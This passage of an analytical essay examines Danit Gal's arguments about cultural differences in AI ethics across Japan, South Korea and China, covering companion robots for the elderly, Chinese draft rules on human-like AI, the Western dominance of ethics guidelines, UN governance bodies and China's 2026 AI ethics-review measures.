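The cultural explanation is also harder to defend. Kwang-yeong Shin, a sociologist at Chung-Ang University whom Cann quotes, suggests that South Koreans accept robots partly because of shamanist attitudes, in which natural or artificial objects might have spiritual power. This is very close to the techno-animism that Gal uses to explain Japan, and if both countries have it, it can't explain the difference between them.

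### Company for lonely people

The main argument for companion-like machines is that many people have no human company to lose. Cann cites Korea-EU Research Centre figures in which "lonely deaths" in South Korea, those of older people who live and die alone, rose from 1,669 in 2015 to 2,880 in 2020. The government has responded in part by distributing Hyodol, a soft doll with big eyes and a friendly smile. It reminds its owner to take medicine, plays songs, gives quizzes, raises an alarm if it detects no movement for some time, and calls for help if the owner holds its hand for more than three seconds.

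In a 2023 study of Hyodol, Heesun Shin and Chihyung Jeon found that the robots shift and redistribute human carers' work rather than replacing the carers. This counters the fear that a doll will become an excuse to withdraw carers, but it doesn't show that the owners feel less lonely. In their review, Yam and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that people disclose more to robot therapists than to human ones, especially about negative topics. They write that this could help people too ashamed to see a human therapist, but warn that those people may then feel less need to confide in anyone else.

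The Hyodol doll is a serious counterexample to the idea that human-like design is bad for people, but it also shows the paradox more clearly than Siri does. Many owners chat with the doll over meals, and the system tracks these conversations for signs of cognitive decline. The monitoring works because owners enjoy the doll's company. An owner who thinks of the doll as a friend may tell it things she would never say to a medical sensor, so she needs to understand that it is also a medical sensor.

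The government hands out companion dolls, which is also hard to reconcile with Gal's claim that South Korean policy "makes a stand against partner AI and robots". It seems to accept partner-like machines when the alternative is an old person alone at home.

### Rules for human-like AI

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft would bar providers from designing services to replace social interaction or encourage dependence. Providers would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

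The ban on designing products to replace social interaction nearly puts Gal's idea of antisocial development into law. It is also sensibly limited, since providers can still offer a warm voice or a companion for the elderly. But it is hard to prove what a company designed a product to do. A chatbot that users enjoy and one that makes them dependent may look the same in the code, and the company earns money from both.

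Products outside East Asia raise the same problems. In 2025 the American chatbot Grok gained Ani, an anime-style female character that encourages users to build up affection to unlock sexual content. Character.AI, an American companion service that had been sued over the deaths of underage users, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

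## Gal's case against a Western-centred AI ethics

Gal objects to letting the West alone write AI ethics, even if one ethics could serve everyone, as the similar trouble that companion chatbots have caused in Beijing and California might suggest. Western-centric AI ethics draws its authors, values and examples mostly from Europe and North America, but its supporters treat it as universal. Gal argues that people who rely on it overlook the debate in China, misread Chinese plans and leave out poorer countries, and that Japan could lose a tradition of its own because of it.

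The imbalance in authorship is real. Ziesche (2023), in *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*, reports that of the 167 guidelines in AlgorithmWatch's inventory in 2020, 15 came from Asia and one from Africa. Asia has about 60 per cent of the world's people but only 9 per cent of the guidelines. AlgorithmWatch is based in Berlin and may well have missed documents that exist only in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, but it would have to have missed a great many to explain the imbalance.

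But a count of documents can't show that their values differ. If the 15 Asian guidelines contained the same principles as the rest, the imbalance would be unfair but would make little difference to the content. Gal's case therefore also depends on whether the missing perspectives would add something new.

### The debate in China

In her 2020 essay in the Nesta collection, Gal calls it a "western misconception" that China lacks debate about AI ethics. She argues that Chinese principles largely match global ones, that the discussions have unprecedented government support, and that China is already exploring how the principles interact with its cultural heritage. Her main evidence is three sets of principles from 2019, each backed by a ministry.

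The Beijing Academy of AI published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 with the science ministry's backing. Gal finds that they closely match international principles but add concrete goals and practices for research, use and governance, as well as planning for AI's long-term development. The Beijing principles also refer to a philosophy of "optimising symbiosis". Yi Zeng, one of the drafters, traces this to harmony, the ideal behind his own Harmonious AI Principles.

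A think tank under the industry ministry released the draft Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline the same month. It also mostly follows global principles, except for Article 10, which calls for companies to carry out ethical reviews and for the industry to develop ways of supervising itself. AI principles rarely have any enforcement behind them, so Gal considers this a significant step, provided the pledge takes effect.

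An expert committee drafted the third document, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI, for the science ministry in June. It has a lot in common with the other two and with global principles. Gal singles out its reference to "human-machine harmony", in which people and AI shape each other, because most principles elsewhere put humans at the centre.

These documents are enough to refute the claim that China has no debate. Gal's claims that they are unique are weaker. She calls the long-term outlook of the Beijing principles unique, but the Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference in California, have a section on longer-term issues. She also calls the vision of humans and AI shaping each other unique, though her own article in Ema and colleagues describes Japan's Society 5.0 as a plan for people to "co-evolve" with robots and AI. She also wasn't a complete outsider, since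 by March 2021 she sat on the executive committee of a network at the Beijing Academy of AI.

*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report from the German think tank MERICS, is much more critical of Beijing but contains even better evidence of a debate, because some of it comes from the public. When Baidu's Robin Li said in 2018 that Chinese people were more willing to trade privacy for convenience, he met intense opposition on social media. In a 2019 survey, over 70 per cent of respondents worried about privacy as facial recognition spread. Someone sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that year over its facial recognition entry system, and won.

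### "Harmony" and "human rights" in party documents

MERICS accepts that companies, academics and citizens take part in the debate, but says the party-state sets strict limits on it. It also warns that familiar words mean something different in official documents. "Human rights" in the Governance Principles doesn't imply support for liberal democratic values. "Societal security" implies stability and placing collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, above individual freedom. MERICS suggests that "human-machine harmony", read alongside the call for "public opinion guidance" in China's 2017 AI plan, may signal an intention to prepare society for more monitoring.

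The reading of "societal security" is well supported. The 2017 plan also proposes using AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes", and the data protection rules restrict companies while leaving the government almost free to use citizens' data for policing. The reading of "harmony" is more of a guess, because it joins phrases from documents published two years apart and Zeng gives the word a quite different meaning. Still, the word is too vague to restrain an official who wants more surveillance.

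This weakens one of Gal's arguments. She treats the match between Chinese and global principles as evidence that the West has misjudged China, but the match is poor evidence if the same words mean different things in each.

Maya Wang, a Human Rights Watch researcher whom Costigan interviewed for the same feature as Gal, rejects the idea that governments can opt out of human rights standards, which she says are "for all governments and all people everywhere". She calls Beijing's complaints about foreign interference a convenient way to silence criticism, and points out that China's own constitution protects religious freedom and expression.

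Wang is right, and Gal could agree with her. Countries can reasonably differ over whether a robot should give sermons, but not over whether police may use AI to single out Uyghurs. Anyone who argues for respecting cultural traditions has to distinguish these cases, because a government can describe almost any practice as part of its tradition.

### Foreign readings of China's 2017 plan

Gal told Costigan that people read the New Generation AI Development Plan, the Chinese government's 2017 strategy, and conclude that China wants to control the world. The Chinese researchers she knew, including those hoping to build conscious AI, had a very different outlook. She thinks foreigners put a "devilish spin" on the plan partly because doing so serves their interests. She also thinks culture matters because it affects how optimistic policymakers are about AI.

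Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, give a similar explanation. Mainland China was mostly closed to the outside world before the 1980s, so it missed the rise of cyberpunk, the kind of science fiction in which governments use technology to control people. They add that China named its surveillance network Skynet, "without irony", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. This itself looks like a misreading, since the Chinese name, Tianwang, more likely comes from a saying in the *Daodejing* that heaven's net has a wide mesh but lets nothing through. The name may therefore make a Chinese reader think of justice catching up with criminals rather than of killer robots, as an American would.

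Translation can also make a plan sound more threatening. MERICS writes that China aims to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Chinese has no word for "the", so "a primary centre" is also a possible translation, and it sounds much less like a plan to beat everyone else.

But we can infer little about the motives of the State Council, which issued the plan, from those of friendly researchers. The plan's line about "group cognition" is alarming even when reported neutrally. The plan's ambition looks more ordinary once we know the cultural background, but the surveillance is just as bad.

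### Poorer countries and global bodies

Gal also told Costigan that the bodies trying to make international AI policy are "inclusive by name". She said developed countries have the time and capacity to take part, while developing countries are still concerned with electricity and running water. The journal issue containing her 2021 article is a small example of this uneven participation. Its editor, Arisa Ema, acknowledges in Ema and colleagues that, for lack of time, the contributors came mainly from Europe and the United States and from among her own acquaintances.

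Later figures support Gal's case. A United Nations advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118 were parties to none. Computer Weekly lists the seven countries as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. Japan is therefore party to all seven initiatives, unlike China and South Korea.

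*The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, defends the arrangement, arguing that these countries took the lead because AI has advanced the most there, and that small, like-minded groups get things done faster. The point about speed is fair, but the one about AI progress isn't, since China is far ahead of Italy in AI and isn't among the seven.

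The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI with a much broader membership. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the countries of 40 members. Eight come from Africa, two from China, and one each from Japan and South Korea, while only 15 come from the European Union, the UK, the US, Canada and Australia combined. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs.

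This is a big improvement on what Gal described, but it doesn't settle her complaint. The panel assesses evidence and doesn't write rules, and including a Ugandan expert doesn't add staff to Uganda's ministries. At the vote in February 2026, China's representative asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against and calling the panel an overreach. This more inclusive body therefore lacks the support of the country with most of the leading AI companies.

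### Japan's phones and Japan's robots

In the 2021 article, Gal describes two ways Japan could go wrong, one of which is isolation. Japan rushed to build its own 3G phone network, then found that other countries had settled on a different standard. Japanese phones became unsellable abroad, and foreign phones had compatibility problems in Japan. The Japanese call this the Galápagos Syndrome, after the islands whose animals evolved apart from the rest of the world. Gal warns that the same could happen to an AI industry too focused on the home market.

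The opposite danger is that Japan aligns too closely with a mostly Western consensus and marginalizes its own heritage. Gal sees a possible clash if other countries demand changes to practices in Japan, where some AI products have drawn ethical criticism for years.

Gal thought Japan had avoided both dangers so far. It played a key role in drafting the G20's AI principles in 2019, co-chaired a working group of the Global Partnership on AI and had observer status on the Council of Europe's AI committee. It did this while keeping its robot priests and virtual companions.

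The comparison with phones is only partly convincing. A phone built for the wrong network doesn't work, but a company can sell the same robot to give sermons in Kyoto and greet hotel guests in Paris. Principles such as respect for human dignity are also too vague to stop anyone from holding a funeral for a robot dog. Alignment would threaten Japanese practices only if it led to binding rules about products, and such rules needn't be Western. The draft rules against emotional dependence on AI, for example, came from China. Japan also helped to write the consensus, so the West didn't simply impose it, though Ohya's account of Japan's own principles suggests some pressure to fit in.

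Jecker and Nakazawa (2022), in *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics*, would change the consensus itself. They start from the survey by Jobin and colleagues, which found eleven values in 84 documents. The five most common, such as privacy and avoiding harm, are about preventing bad outcomes, and Jecker and Nakazawa link them to Western fears of robots. They link the other six (doing good, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity) to Japan's optimism about technology, and want international guidance to give these six more weight so that caution and optimism balance each other.

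Balancing caution with optimism is sensible, but the national labels are poor. Freedom and autonomy are among the most Western values, and Fung and Etienne treat individual freedom as a foundation of the EU's approach. Jecker and Nakazawa use the Japanese government's "moonshot" research goals to spell out the Japanese values, but one of those goals, building a fault-tolerant quantum computer, is a research project rather than an ethical value.

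South Koreans appear to be at least as optimistic about AI as the Japanese, even though Gal places South Korea at the end of the spectrum where AI is seen as a tool. In a 2020 Pew survey, 69 per cent of people in South Korea thought AI had been good for society, compared with 65 per cent in Japan and 47 per cent in the United States.

### Similar principles and different traditions

Although Gal puts great weight on distinct traditions, her conclusion about China is, surprisingly, that there are "more similarities than differences" between countries at this stage. She writes that everyone is in the same boat with "very similar oars". The main exception is harmony, which she considers unique to China as an ethical principle for AI, though it hadn't yet moved beyond discussion to a more practical role. If Gal's case rested on this alone, including Chinese voices would be fair but would change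 very little.

The two positions are compatible if the countries have similar principles and problems but their people differ in how they interpret the principles and live with the machines. This reading fits Gal's habit of looking beyond official documents and her expectation that similarities and differences would become easier to see once countries put their principles into practice.

This reading holds up fairly well for Japan. Researchers found that Japanese players felt guiltier than Americans about exploiting an AI, a difference that no list of principles would reveal.

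The case holds for China mainly because of politics, which matters more here than Gal's account of harmony suggests. Fung and Etienne compared China's Governance Principles with the EU's guidelines. The EU requires AI development to be fair, while under the Chinese principles, prejudice and discrimination should be removed "as much as possible". Both documents protect privacy, but the EU's protections cover the state as well as companies, while the Chinese state keeps full access to personal data.

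Fung and Etienne trace this to a Confucian tradition of trusting rulers and say that Chinese citizens readily accept it. The Hangzhou lawsuit and the facial recognition survey suggest that many have doubts. A one-party government also has an obvious interest in keeping access to its citizens' data, whatever its philosophical tradition.

They conclude that the two sets of principles are complementary and that countries should adopt both. A country can do this for fairness, by setting a minimum standard and still aiming higher, but not for privacy, because people can't be protected from the state while it has full access to their data.

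Jecker and Nakazawa cite ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who hold that misunderstanding, rather than disagreement, is a main source of distrust between North America and East Asia over AI ethics. Gal's view is similar, and foreign reactions to the 2017 plan support it. On state surveillance, however, understanding the two positions better only makes the disagreement clearer. Countries can still cooperate on other issues. For example, a Confucian and a liberal could both support a ban on chatbots that manipulate children, for different reasons.

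Ziesche is optimistic about combining traditions. He compared ten non-Western concepts with Western lists of principles and judged seven fully compatible, including techno-animism, and three partly compatible, including China's virtuous government and harmonious society. These are one author's judgements, and almost any concept is compatible with a principle as general as "well-being".

### China's 2026 ethics reviews

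Gal expected China to move from principles to action, and to explore further how its philosophy applies to AI. In April 2026, ten government departments issued trial measures on ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Universities, research institutes, health institutions and companies that work on AI must set up ethics committees. The person in charge of a project that may pose ethical risks must submit a plan, a risk assessment and emergency measures. The committee normally decides within 30 days and then reviews approved projects at least once a year.

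Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. China Electronics News lists three kinds: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can mobilize public opinion or guide social consciousness; and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks.

Gal was right about the move to action. She also identified ethical reviews as the distinctive part of the Joint Pledge, and they are now an official requirement. But ethics committees are not a particularly Chinese tradition. Western hospitals have had them for decades, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) compares the continuing checks to the regulation of medicines and medical research.

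Harmony has fared worse, appearing once in the Chinese text, in Article 1, as one of several qualities that innovation should have. It is missing from the seven principles in Article 3 and from the six criteria for reviewers, which are human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Geopolitechs finds these criteria broadly in line with the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act, though with more emphasis on control in practice. For instance, reviewers must ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operation, a test that suits a tool better than the partner Zeng has in mind.

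The measures also have a political side. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, explains in its introduction to the draft version that the committees must confirm that AI doesn't "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The extra review for models that can mobilize public opinion also suggests a political aim. Both requirements support MERICS's reading of "societal security" and suggest that China's clearest departures from Western rules come more from party rule than from the philosophy of harmony.

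In May 2026 China's industry ministry began a pilot programme in regions with national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. The committees' decisions could still give harmony a practical meaning. If a committee rejected a companion robot for coming between its owner and the owner's family, and gave harmony as the reason, its decision would be much better evidence for Gal's expectation than another set of principles.
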